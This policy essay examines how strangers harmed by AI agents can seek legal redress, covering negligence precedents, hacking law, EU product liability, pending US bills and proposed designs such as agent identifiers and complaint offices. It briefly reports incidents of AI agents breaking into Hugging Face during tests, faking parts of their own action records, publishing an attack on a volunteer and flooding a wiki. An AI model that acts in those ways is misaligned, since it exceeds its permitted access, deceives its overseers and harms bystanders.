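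Britain followed with *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932). A friend bought May Donoghue a ginger beer in a Scottish café, and she said the bottle had a decomposed snail in it. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the manufacturer could owe her a duty of care even though she hadn't bought the drink. Under Lord Atkin's test, people must take reasonable care not to injure anyone so closely and directly affected by their actions that they ought to have that person in mind. The duty now depended on foreseeable harm instead of a contract, and the words "closely and directly" set the kind of limit that Abinger had found missing.

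MacPherson and Donoghue were both using the product, and courts took longer to let bystanders sue. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car with an allegedly faulty drive shaft swerved into oncoming traffic. California's Supreme Court let the people in the other car sue the manufacturer without proving negligence. It reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, who can inspect a product and choose a different one. That reasoning also applies to Paul, who had no say in which travel agent Anna used.

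The parallel is weakest in the type of loss. The plaintiffs in these cases were physically injured, and courts are much more reluctant to compensate *pure economic loss*, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Cardozo himself refused to let a lender sue a company's accountants for a careless audit, because the number of possible claimants had no clear limit. Paul lost the price of a ticket, so his claim is closer to the lender's than to MacPherson's.

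Donoghue also knew whom to sue, because the manufacturer's name was on the bottle. The bottle was sealed, so nobody could have altered its contents on the way to her. But an AI agent's behaviour depends partly on what its operator and user tell it, so the developer can blame them.

### What a claimant would have to show

A third party first has to identify someone to sue. When a wrongdoer is anonymous, an American claimant can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order a company such as GitHub to hand over the account details. Scott Shambaugh could have tried this against the operator of the agent that attacked him, but he would have been paying a lawyer to identify someone who might have had no money or lived in another country.

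The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require foreign developers to appoint representatives who can accept court papers, and the government would keep a public list of them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. This would help someone who already knew which developer to sue, but it wouldn't identify a person running an agent at home.

The claimant must next prove *duty, fault or defect*. In a negligence claim, this means showing that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused foreseeable harm. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and liability, points out that this is difficult with agents because their actions are hard to predict. If nobody could have foreseen a mistake, it's hard to show that more care would have prevented it.

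Paul would have a decent argument on fault, because confusing two passengers with the same surname is a foreseeable mistake and the start-up's prompt did nothing to prevent it. Establishing a duty of care would be harder, because his loss is purely economic.

Under strict liability, a person suing doesn't have to prove carelessness. It applies to some dangerous activities and, in many places, to defective products, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes recent American decisions that treat AI systems as products. In one of them, *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product claim against a chatbot's developer proceed, though the claim concerned harm to the chatbot's own user.

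*Causation* is difficult when several parties contribute to one mistake. The model picked the wrong reference, the start-up designed the prompt, Anna clicked yes, and the airline accepted a surname and a reference as proof of identity. Each party can say the harm wouldn't have happened without the others.

Interface suggests dividing responsibility by how much control the user has. Its model is the UK's law on self-driving cars, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer when the car drives itself. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. Users would carry most of the liability at the lowest two levels, and developers would carry most of it at the highest. At the middle levels, where Anna's agent probably belongs, responsibility only "begins transitioning", so a court would still have to decide how to split it.

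Another solution is *joint and several liability*, under which a claimant can recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies. The companies then divide the cost among themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes letting courts hold developers, distributors and deployers liable in this way. Paul could then recover his whole loss as long as one of the responsible companies was solvent. The bill would also cancel contract terms that pass a leading AI developer's liability on to its business customers.

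Most small claims would fail for lack of *a loss worth the cost of a suit*. Suppose Paul's new ticket cost $400 and he had a 60% chance of winning. His expected gain would be $240, which wouldn't pay for much of a lawyer's time. If a lawyer charged $3,000, the loss would have to exceed $5,000 for suing to make financial sense at those odds.

Small claims courts can make suing worthwhile if the defendant is known. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees, because its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But Moffatt was a customer, had a record of the conversation and knew which airline he was dealing with.

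### Who "accesses" a website when an agent does?

Agents often do harm by getting into somebody else's account or computer, so victims might sue under hacking law. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows victims to sue and prosecutors to bring charges. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, made it harder to use the Act against companies that supply agents.

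Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose web browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon objected that the assistant was entering customers' password-protected accounts without its permission and without identifying itself as an AI. A lower court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out, and the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the reasoning:

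1. The Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person and not a software tool.
2. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions.
3. Perplexity's servers therefore never communicate directly with Amazon's.
4. So the person accessing Amazon is the user, and Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity.

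California's own hacking law defines access more broadly, but it also focuses on the person who accesses a computer or causes the access. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, therefore describes the court's reasoning under that law as largely identical. The EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

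The ruling is narrow. The court was assessing Amazon's chances early in the case, not issuing a final judgment, and it left open claims based on contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence). It also said the answer might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. An obvious example would be an agent that runs entirely in a company's data centre.

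The ruling could mean that nobody is liable to Paul under the hacking statute. On its reasoning, if the start-up's agent works through Anna's browser, then Anna accessed the airline's system and the start-up didn't, even though it designed the agent. But Anna meant to cancel her own flight. Paul's loss might not count anyway, because the Act requires at least $5,000 of loss within a year and mostly covers the cost of investigating and repairing damage to computers.

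In the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the companies had no outside user to blame because they were running the tests themselves. But Techdirt reported a general consensus that hacking charges are unlikely, partly because the Act requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. At a security conference in August, OpenAI's staff repeatedly said that the AI had acted in a way the company "did not intend", according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026).

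The case of Robert Morris shows how much depends on intent. In 1988 he released a self-copying program, the Morris worm, which disabled a large part of the early internet. He hadn't meant to do so much damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access. OpenAI can say it intended neither the access nor the damage. That may well be true, but under this defence a company could be better protected when it has less control over its agents.

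### The Federal Trade Commission's position

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson rejects the idea that an autonomous agent leaves nobody responsible. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also thinks that talking about agents as if they were people helps companies avoid liability (Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). Within days, there were reports that the FTC had opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over the recent incidents.

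Ferguson has been more lenient towards developers whose customers might misuse a general-purpose tool. In 2024 he opposed penalising Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the FTC later cancelled its order against the company. The two positions are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether companies in the middle of the supply chain are responsible. On Ferguson's view, the start-up would probably be responsible for the agent that cancelled Paul's flight, but the company that made the underlying model might not be.

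The FTC could help with harms too small to sue over. The law against unfair business practices requires a substantial injury, and the agency has long held that a small harm to many people can qualify. But individuals can't sue under that law, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the FTC to recover money for victims. An investigation might therefore change how OpenAI runs its tests without compensating the person who cleaned up the German wiki.

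### When the output itself is the harm

People depicted in AI output have sued AI companies more often than bystanders have, mostly for defamation and with mixed results. In the best-known American case, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. The judge noted that ChatGPT warned users about errors, that the journalist hadn't believed the claim, and that Walters hadn't shown any damage.

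Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot about the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and Meta settled in August 2025. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over a false statement in an AI-written search summary, saying it had lost customers as a result. By late 2025, no American claimant seemed to have won damages at trial over something a chatbot wrote.

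Being a user can make a claim harder. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine confused him with a convicted criminal who had a similar name. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration because he had accepted Microsoft's terms as a user. Someone who has never used the service hasn't signed away the right to go to court. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images. Those users may therefore find it harder to sue than an outsider would.

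Some of the defences that worked against Walters are unavailable when an agent publishes its own posts. The agent that attacked Shambaugh wrote on a blog that anyone could read and take seriously. However, American law protects opinions, and much of the post accused him of prejudice, which a court might regard as opinion. He would also have needed the operator's name to sue them.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

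The EU has gone further than the US in adapting product law to software. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into their own law. It counts software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

The directive also deals with several problems that claimants face in a supply chain. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, so a model company couldn't avoid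 liability simply because a start-up sold the agent.

Any individual, but not a company, can claim for a covered loss, whether or not they bought or used the product. The covered losses are death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. The directive doesn't cover pure economic loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination, though other laws may.

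| Person or organisation harmed | Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Paul | The price of a seat | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| The plumbers | A morning's work | No, for the same reason |
| A volunteer attacked as Shambaugh was | Reputation | Only if it caused medically recognised harm |
| A company hacked as Hugging Face was | Security and staff time | No, because only individuals can claim |
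| Somebody whose family photos an agent deletes | Personal data | Yes, if a defect caused it |

The directive therefore solves many of the problems of proof but excludes most of the losses that agents are known to have caused so far. It would help injured people much more if agents began to cause physical harm. It also exempts free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, which could matter for agents that hobbyists run at home.

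A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of the gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make negligence claims easier, with rules on disclosing evidence about high-risk systems and a presumption that certain failures had caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute supported the directive but argued in its *AI Liability Directive executive summary* that claimants would struggle as long as they had to prove fault, and recommended strict liability for general-purpose systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. People whose loss falls outside product law still have to rely on the ordinary law of their own country.

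### Can lawsuits do the work of new rules?

The Trump administration thinks existing liability law is a better way to hold AI companies accountable than new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable for what they build was the best way to guarantee safety, and David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, takes a similar view. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, describes their case and legal experts' doubts.

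Liability has advantages. A negligence claim can cover an agent's mistake even if no legislator anticipated it. A company that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to test its agents before release, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out. *MacPherson* shows that judges can extend protection to strangers without new legislation. A California court has already let Derek Mobley's claim proceed against a software vendor that wasn't his prospective employer.

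The critics' best argument is that agents can do things for which no person is legally liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws fit agents badly because they depend on a person's intent. Neither objection rules out a negligence claim, but a third party who brought one would again face the problems of economic loss and proof.

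Lawsuits also deter companies only to the extent that victims sue. Suppose an agent costs 10,000 strangers $100 each, for a total of $1 million. If 1% of them sue and all win, the company pays $10,000 in damages. It would have no financial reason to spend $50,000 on a check that prevented all the harm. Class actions can help by combining claims, but someone has to find the victims and show that their cases are similar enough to combine. An operator who expects to remain anonymous has even less reason to worry about being sued.

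Experts also disagree about who should pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, describes ordinary liability as a "stick" and immunity from it as a "carrot" that governments could offer in exchange for audits and openness (*The Stick the Carrot and the Net*, 2025). Immunity might produce better information about incidents, since companies could admit mistakes without helping somebody sue them. But an injured third party would lose the right to sue and would bear the loss unless the law provided another source of compensation.

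### The bills in Congress

Several American proposals would make it easier to sue without waiting for the courts. None had become law by early December 2026.

- **The AI LEAD Act** would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties sue developers, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* explains.
- **The Hawley–Murphy bill** would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.
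- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

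The SAFE AI Act's clause addresses the gap left by hacking law most directly, because a developer could no longer escape liability by showing that it hadn't meant the harm. The sponsors released the text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Their announcement of an outline two weeks earlier, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), had mentioned civil penalties but not liability to victims. The clause adds a way for victims to seek compensation, which civil penalties don't necessarily provide.

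The reach of the draft's liability regime would depend on what "unintended" and "developer" mean in practice. If the operator ordered the attack on Shambaugh, for example, the attack was intended, at least by the operator. The draft mainly regulates companies that build the most advanced models, so Paul would probably have to sue the model's developer rather than the start-up that wrote the misleading prompt. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the liability regime ambitious but note that most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

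The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) would go further for the worst cases. It would let people sue over catastrophic harm from a model up to five years after a developer released its weights, even if someone else had modified the model. It would also forbid forced arbitration and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. Because the bill is aimed at catastrophes, it would do nothing about a cancelled booking.

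### Why Hugging Face didn't sue

Hugging Face was better placed to sue than almost any other third party. OpenAI had admitted its models were responsible, so Hugging Face didn't have to search for a defendant. It also had its own records of the break-in, a loss it could measure in staff time and repairs, and enough money for lawyers.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose to negotiate. On 25 July he said he had met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million in computing power to build cyber defences, and for details of the hack that others in the industry could study (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). He wanted every execution trace, the step-by-step record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared later that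 month. On 18 August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still hadn't released a full technical account.

Some good reasons to negotiate have nothing to do with gaps in the law. Damages generally cover what the victim lost, and Hugging Face probably didn't lose anything close to $100 million. A lawsuit might have produced the traces, but it could have taken years and kept them confidential, and Delangue wanted other companies to learn from them. He also presented the hack as a problem for the whole industry. TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* noted that some security researchers instead blamed a badly configured test, an explanation that would have better supported suing OpenAI for carelessness.

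Hugging Face's decision not to sue is therefore weak evidence that a lawsuit would have failed. It is better evidence against relying on victims to enforce the rules, because even a well-funded victim can have self-interested reasons not to sue a defendant that has confessed. Hugging Face may still be able to use the threat of a lawsuit in negotiations, since it generally has two years to bring a civil claim under the hacking statute. The moderator of the German wiki has far less bargaining power, and it would be hard to turn tens of hours of unpaid work into a claim large enough for a lawyer to take.

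## What would a better complaint channel look like?

Hugging Face could negotiate with OpenAI because it knew whose models had broken in and had some bargaining power. Paul and the plumbers had neither that knowledge nor that power. Five designs could supply part of what they lacked: an identifier that agents must show, a record of each consequential action, an office that accepts any complaint, a fund for victims of untraceable agents, and a say for affected people before harm occurs.

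*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) names four kinds of remedy in the complaint path: *recourse* (stopping a harm), *repair* (correcting it), *reparation* (compensating for it) and *prevention* (keeping it from happening). Which kind matters depends on the case. Paul's flight was full, so he needed reparation, while the German wiki's moderator first needed recourse, because the agents kept making new pages.

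According to Hopkins and colleagues, redress must also be achievable, and the parties who would have to act must either agree to it or face someone who can make them act. A new ticket for Paul is easily achievable, but nobody at the start-up has any reason to agree to it.

### An identifier and a contact point

Under the first design, an agent shows an identifier and a contact address whenever it affects somebody else. These could go in an email signature, an account profile or the request an agent sends to a website. The letting agency's agent would end its message to the plumber by saying that an AI agent sent it on the agency's behalf, and by giving a reference number and an address where a person reads complaints.

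Number plates let people trace a car's owner, but delivery robots offer a closer model for an AI complaint channel. Since 2017, Virginia has required each robot to carry a marker with its owner's name, contact details and a unique number. Someone hit by a robot can ring the company without knowing anything about robots.

California faced a similar problem with driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, state law has let an officer send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must pass to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice doesn't impose a fine, but the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit. The rule establishes who receives the complaint without anyone first having to decide who was at fault. However, only police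 officers can send a notice, so a cyclist cut off by a driverless car can't use this channel.

People at the scene can see a car or a robot, but only the airline's computers had contact with Anna's agent, so Paul never saw it. Unless the airline stored the agent's identifier with the cancellation and gave it to Paul when he asked, the identifier would be one more piece of evidence he couldn't get.

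Engineers are already building some of what a better complaint channel needs. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, launched the Agent Name Service on 10 November 2026. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, compares it to the system of domain names and security certificates that lets people check who is behind a website. But a complainant also needs to know who is legally responsible for an agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can't show this, although they can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act. They propose an independent registry that ties every agent to an identified legal person. The proposal is untested, and they list empirical validation among the open questions.

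An identifier would mainly give victims recourse by naming a responsible party they could ask to switch the agent off. It would also give notice to people who deal with the agent directly, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to reply to a complaint.

### Does anyone have to disclose that an agent is acting?

The law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, has dealt with a version of this question for centuries. The person an agent acts for is called the *principal*. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that a third party needs to know about the principal to judge whether to do business with them, and so that liability falls on the right party in a dispute. The paper calls the lack of this information in AI the *disclosure problem*. Computer scientists have mostly studied the relationship between an agent and its user, and paid little attention to the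 people an agent deals with.

Agency law generally allows an agent to keep the principal secret. But a human agent who does this when making a contract usually becomes personally liable under it, so the other side still has someone to sue. Software can't be liable in this way, so when an AI agent doesn't name its principal, the third party loses that substitute defendant. This seems a good reason to have a stricter disclosure rule for AI agents than for human ones.

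Riedl and Desai want developers to treat disclosure as part of aligning an agent with human values, alongside the usual aims of making it helpful, honest and harmless. In a companion article, *Responsible AI Agents*, they argue that people must remain responsible for what agents do and that agents shouldn't have legal personhood.

To complain, the plumber needs the name of the agent's principal, the letting agency, more than he needs to know that he is dealing with an AI. Agency law deals with disclosing the principal, while Article 50 of the EU AI Act deals with disclosing the AI. An agent that wrote only "I am an AI assistant" could satisfy Article 50 and still leave him with nobody to complain to.

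The agency argument also has limited reach. Riedl and Desai write about online commerce, where two sides make a contract at a distance. That covers the plumber, but it doesn't obviously cover Paul, who made no contract with Anna, or Scott Shambaugh, who was the subject of a blog post. The case for disclosure to Paul and Shambaugh has to rest on the harm done to them, and the disclosure would have to come from whoever runs the website as well as from the agent.

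### Can operators stay anonymous?

Some operators have good reasons to hide their names. A dissident might use an agent to collect reports of police violence, and a hobbyist whose agent annoys a popular programmer might receive threats. Shambaugh shared that worry when he withheld clues to the location of the operator in his case.

The identifier doesn't have to reveal the operator's name to everyone. In Britain anybody can read a number plate, but the licensing agency gives the keeper's details only to people with a reasonable cause, such as a collision. An agent's identifier could work the same way. The company that issued it would know who the operator was, forward messages to them, and release the name only to a court or regulator. Threats would still get through, but the sender wouldn't learn where the operator lived.

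Since 2018, domain registrars have hidden most website owners' personal details because of EU data protection law. They offer a forwarding address or web form instead, but nothing guarantees that the owner reads the messages. A complaint relay for AI agents could fail in the same way, so it would need a deadline, after which unanswered complaints would go to someone with the power to obtain the owner's name.

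A dissident with a hostile government would still be taking a risk, because a court that can obtain a name for Paul can also obtain one for the police. It would help to require identifiers only for agents that take certain actions, such as cancelling bookings or publishing accusations against private people. An agent that only reads public pages could then go without one.

### A record that the affected person can see

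Shi and DiFranzo, who found few documented ways to contest an agent's actions, propose giving each consequential action its own identifier and record. The record would connect the original request, the permission the agent had, the step it took, the data it touched and the time. Different people would see different parts of the record. Developers could see the whole sequence of steps, and an auditor could see which policies applied.

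The affected person would see only the action that involved them, the authority the agent claimed, the responsible company and how to seek a correction. Paul might see that an agent run by the start-up cancelled his booking at 14:02 on Tuesday, citing a customer's instruction to cancel the customer's own flight. That would prove his case without revealing Anna's name or the contents of her inbox.

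Credit files are the nearest precedent. A credit bureau keeps records on people who never chose to be its customers. In the US, they can see their file, dispute an entry and usually get an investigation within 30 days. In a study the Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012, about one in five people who checked their files found an error that a bureau corrected after they disputed it.

The record supplies evidence and makes repair practical, because an operator can only reverse an action it can identify. It can also help prevent harm. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that permissions should name people as well as resources, so that access to a customer's account doesn't imply authority over every traveller. They want stronger checks before actions that can't be undone. A rule that compared the traveller's full name with the customer's would have saved Paul's seat.

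The main objection is surveillance, because a complete record of an office agent is also a record of what the staff read, wrote and asked for. Only nine of the 63 documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined dealt clearly with privacy or surveillance. They propose limiting who can see each part, deleting records after a set time, and preserving the relevant ones when a dispute begins. These measures are sensible, but they can't remove the trade-off between protecting privacy and keeping evidence. If the start-up deletes its records after 30 days and Paul discovers the cancellation at the airport six weeks later, the evidence will be gone.

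The record also has to be accurate, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had faked parts of theirs. So the agent should not be able to tamper with the software that writes the record, and ideally the operator shouldn't be able to either.

### One office that takes every complaint

An intake office would find the right company for the person complaining. Paul would fill in one form saying that somebody cancelled his booking and that he suspects a machine did it. The office would ask the airline for its log, trace the request to the start-up, and forward the complaint with a deadline for a reply. It would need the legal power to demand records and names from each company along the way, because otherwise it could only collect complaints.

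Hopkins and colleagues give a hypothetical example of why a victim can't do this alone. A company updates software that transcribes doctors' dictation, and the new version mistranscribes some medical terms spoken in certain accents. The errors enter patients' records, which another company's tool uses to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool's predictions get worse, and its maker may not know that the transcription company exists. Switching to a rival sepsis tool might not help a hospital, because the rival tool would use the same faulty records.

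The company that runs the records system, however, deals with everyone involved and is well placed to notice what changed. So is an airline when an agent cancels a flight. The intake office should therefore start with companies in this position. Hopkins and colleagues expect that a company that owned the whole chain could repair the fault more easily but would have little incentive to admit it or pay compensation. That suggests merging the products wouldn't remove the need for an outside office.

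Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is a useful model. It is free for consumers, and its decision binds the firm if the consumer accepts it. Firms generally have eight weeks to answer a complaint before the ombudsman can step in. But the complainant normally has to be a customer and has to know which firm to name, and an office for complaints about AI agents would have to drop both conditions.

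This design gives third parties standing and a body that can act on their complaints and compel evidence. If the body could only forward complaints, it might achieve recourse in easy cases. If it could also make binding awards, like the ombudsman, it could provide repair and reparation as well. A national office would still struggle with an operator abroad.

### A flood of AI-written complaints

An office that has to accept every complaint is easy to abuse, and AI makes writing complaints almost effortless. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 after receiving a series of worthless reports written by AI. Someone with a grudge could send thousands of plausible complaints about a rival's agent in an afternoon.

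Suppose the office can read 1,000 complaints a week and receives 900 genuine ones and 20,000 fakes. If it picks at random, a genuine complaint has about a 5% chance of being read that week. Now suppose each complaint can include an action identifier, and a computer can check the record to see whether that action took place. If the check removed 95% of the fakes, the chance would rise to about 53%.

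The people who most need the office have no identifier to quote, so Paul's complaint would go in the slow queue with the fake ones. The office could let websites submit complaints for their customers, since the airline can look up the identifier even if Paul can't.

Fees are another filter. In April 2025, the Financial Ombudsman began charging professional representatives £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, and it charges less if the consumer wins. Individuals still pay nothing. A similar fee would discourage bulk complainers, but charities that complain for people who can't would have to be exempt. Banning AI-written complaints would be a mistake, because an AI tool can help a person with little English or little time to set out a genuine case.

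### A fund for untraceable agents

When a driver in Britain hits someone and flees, the Motor Insurers' Bureau can pay the victim with money from motor insurers. Under a similar scheme for AI agents, operators would insure themselves against harm to third parties, and a fund would pay when the operator had no insurance or nobody could find them. Washington State already requires companies that run delivery robots to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance.

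The hit-and-run model has a gap because the British fund generally pays for property damaged by an untraced driver only if somebody also suffered a significant injury. Without that rule, a driver could damage his own property and blame a stranger. Most known losses from AI agents are losses of money, time and data, which are also easy to invent.

Compensation for oil tanker spills is a better precedent. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds can pay fishermen and hotel owners for lost earnings after a spill, even when nobody identifies the ship, as long as the claimant shows that the oil came from a tanker. A similar fund for harm caused by agents could pay Paul if he showed that an agent probably cancelled his flight, even if he couldn't say whose it was. The airline's log might be enough evidence. The plumber would find it harder to show that an agent was involved if the only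 evidence was an ordinary-looking email.

A small levy might cover the payouts. Suppose one task in 100,000 costs a stranger $100, and the operator can't be found in half of those cases. The levy would need to be a twentieth of a cent per task. If investigating each claim cost another $200, the levy would have to triple, and two-thirds of it would pay for investigations. Paying small claims on light evidence would be cheaper, as long as the losses to fraud were smaller than the savings on investigations.

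Nobody knows the real rate of harm, which is why these figures are invented and why insurers are wary. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses, effective January 2026, that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A government could start with a fund, collect data on claims, and make insurance compulsory once insurers can price it.

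A fund compensates people who have been harmed but does very little else. It can even weaken prevention, because careful operators pay for the harm careless ones cause. Letting the fund recover its money from the responsible operator, if one is identified later, would partly correct this.

### A say before harm

The last design is meant to influence how companies build agents in the first place. Several AI companies have tried panels of the public. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) describes citizens' assemblies at Meta and an exercise in which Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models.

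They doubt that such panels are enough. The people affected by a general-purpose model change as others find new uses for it, so it is hard to say who should sit on a panel. Companies also choose the questions, and the paper cites research that found commercial labs tend to run quick, narrow consultations and seldom let the public help define the problem. Companies decide what to do with the answers too, so if a panel recommended that agents show an identifier, the company could ignore it.

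Cohen and Suzor would add *contestability*, the ability of outsiders to challenge a company's decision once it is made. Among other things, groups must be able to organise, have ways to act together and get information the company doesn't control. EU data protection law offers a precedent, since it lets qualified non-profits complain on a person's behalf, and member states can let them act without being asked. An association of small tradespeople could notice that letting agencies' software cancels jobs at short notice, which no single plumber would see. But such groups may speak for their funders or their most vocal members.

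Companies can also write third parties into the guidance they give their models. OpenAI published a new version of its guidance, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. One is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected. Another is harm minimisation, which covers the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) already aimed to prevent serious harm to "users or others".

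Under the new Spec, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. This rule bears directly on the break-ins of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects matter just as much. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI now lets users override a separate principle on controlling and communicating side effects, but relays a view that this changes little in practice. The user is often the wrong person to hold that power, because the side effects fall on somebody else.

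The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude deals with outsiders more explicitly. Under it, Claude should consider the interests of people it isn't working for, and shouldn't harm or deceive them on behalf of the person it is working for. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

Under both documents, a third party has interests but gives no instructions and has no way to object if the model ignores those interests. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Better guidance might have restrained the agent that attacked Shambaugh, but it would have done less for Paul. Anna's agent thought the booking was hers, and a considerate agent can make that mistake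 too.

The table rates the five designs on their own, assuming that the law requires them and operators comply.

| Link | Identifier | Action record | Intake office | Fund | Say before harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Part | Part | Part | No | No |
| Named responsible party | Yes | Yes | Part | Not needed | No |
| Standing | No | Part | Yes | Yes, for covered losses | Only before harm |
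| Evidence | No | Yes | Part | No | No |
| Body with power to act | No | No | Yes | Yes, to pay | No |
| Remedy | Recourse | Repair, some prevention | Depends on its powers | Reparation | Prevention |

The first three together would cover most of the complaint process. Notice would still be weak, because someone who thinks a person cancelled the booking won't look for an identifier. The site where the agent acted would have to show it without being asked.

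### What would it cost a small developer?

Storing the records is cheap. If a start-up's agents take 10,000 consequential actions a day and each record is two kilobytes, a year of records comes to about 7.3 gigabytes, which costs well under a dollar a month to keep online. Writing the software costs more, but small companies could share an open-source version.

Having people handle complaints costs more. If one action in 10,000 led to a complaint and each took an hour to handle, the start-up would spend an hour a day on strangers' complaints. A large company wouldn't notice, but a founder working alone would, and might reasonably say that the rule protects big competitors. At present, though, the plumber or the wiki's moderator spends that hour without having agreed to.

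The rules could exempt agents that only read or draft, and charge a levy only on operators above a certain size. The oil funds similarly collect only from those who receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea. A blanket exemption for small operators would be harder to justify, since the agent that attacked Shambaugh belonged to one person.

### Agents that register nowhere

Anyone with a good enough computer can download an AI model and run an agent without asking a company, so no registry will contain every agent. The number-plate comparison fails here because an agent without an identifier looks like a person using a browser, while a car without plates is easy to notice.

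Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. An airline, for example, could refuse cancellations from any software without an identifier. This would stop agents that announce themselves, but an agent using a customer's browser and password is hard to distinguish from the customer. Stricter checks would catch more of these agents but would also lock out people who browse anonymously or rely on assistive software.

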